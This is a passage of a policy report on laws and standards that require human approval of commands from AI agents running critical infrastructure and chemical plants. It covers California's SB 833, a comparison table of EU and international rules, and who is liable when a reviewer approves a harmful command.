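SB 833 would have come much closer to requiring human approval of every command. It would have applied to state agencies that use AI to run critical infrastructure or control access to it. A person would have had to monitor the AI in real time and approve "any plan or action" before it ran, according to the text in CalMatters' *SB 833* (2025).

The California Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to 0 in June 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), but an Assembly committee held it on 13 August 2026. The legislative session has since ended, so supporters would have to introduce a new bill.

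The bill's approval rule was probably too broad, because a person would have had to approve every action, even opening a cooling valve on an overheating reactor. An agency could switch to periodic reviews if prior approval would substantially disrupt the system. But this exception covered the AI system as a whole, so an agency could have dropped prior approval for every command because one was urgent. Sorting commands by risk and by the time available to review them would avoid this.

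An earlier version of the bill would also have required companies to report deaths, serious injuries and major disruptions that AI had caused or contributed to. They would have had four hours to report incidents that posed an urgent, continuing threat. Legislators removed these requirements before the bill stalled. They might have been more useful than the rest of the bill, because nobody knows how often agents cause accidents in plants.

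### Binding duties, voluntary advice and gaps

| Rule | Status | Relevant duty or advice | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 guidance | Voluntary | Involve people in critical decisions and keep a fallback | How reliable the reviewers must be |
| EU AI Act | Binding from December 2027 for infrastructure and August 2028 for products | Let competent people override and stop the system | Approval before a command, and most chemical plants |
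| EU Machinery Regulation | Binding from January 2027 | Prevent hazards from remote connections | AI-specific requirements, possibly until August 2028 |
| IEC 61511 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Keep the SIS independent and control changes to it | Ordinary setpoint changes |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it | Limit each account's permissions and check inputs | Valid commands sent at the wrong time |
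| US process safety rule | Binding on sites with enough of certain chemicals | Assess changes before making them | Other sites, and routine commands |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Binding in countries that apply them | Manage cyberattack risks and update software safely | Mistakes by an authorised agent |
| California's AB 1777 | Binding in California | Clear cars from an area on request | How quickly staff answer the cars |

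### Who is liable when a reviewer approves a harmful command?

No court appears to have decided a case in which an AI agent's command injured someone after a person approved it. How a court rules will depend on the country and on whether the case is about compensation or a crime.

An injured person would usually seek compensation from the plant's owner, because employers are generally liable for employees' negligence at work. The agent's supplier could also be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the supplier was careless.

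Under the directive, a supplier's liability is not reduced when someone else's action also contributed to the harm. If a defective agent harmed a neighbour of the plant, its supplier would have to compensate the neighbour even if an operator had clicked "approve". If the operator were injured, however, a court could reduce the compensation to reflect the operator's own fault.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on the makers of AI systems and the companies that use them, not on the reviewers those companies employ. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say the Act divides responsibility for automation bias asymmetrically between makers and users, and they describe difficulties in enforcing the duty to make people aware of this bias. Even so, a company that gave one operator hundreds of requests and a few seconds for each would find it hard to argue that it had provided the necessary support.

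Criminal law can treat the individual more harshly than the company. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber but charged the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

Her phone had distracted her, so the case offers little guidance on a reviewer who was paying attention. An attentive reviewer's legal position would depend largely on what the screen showed. An operator who ignored a warning that the relief valve was isolated is in a much weaker position than one whose screen wrongly showed the isolation valve as open. A plant that does not save the readings with each approval may be unable to prove what the operator's screen showed.
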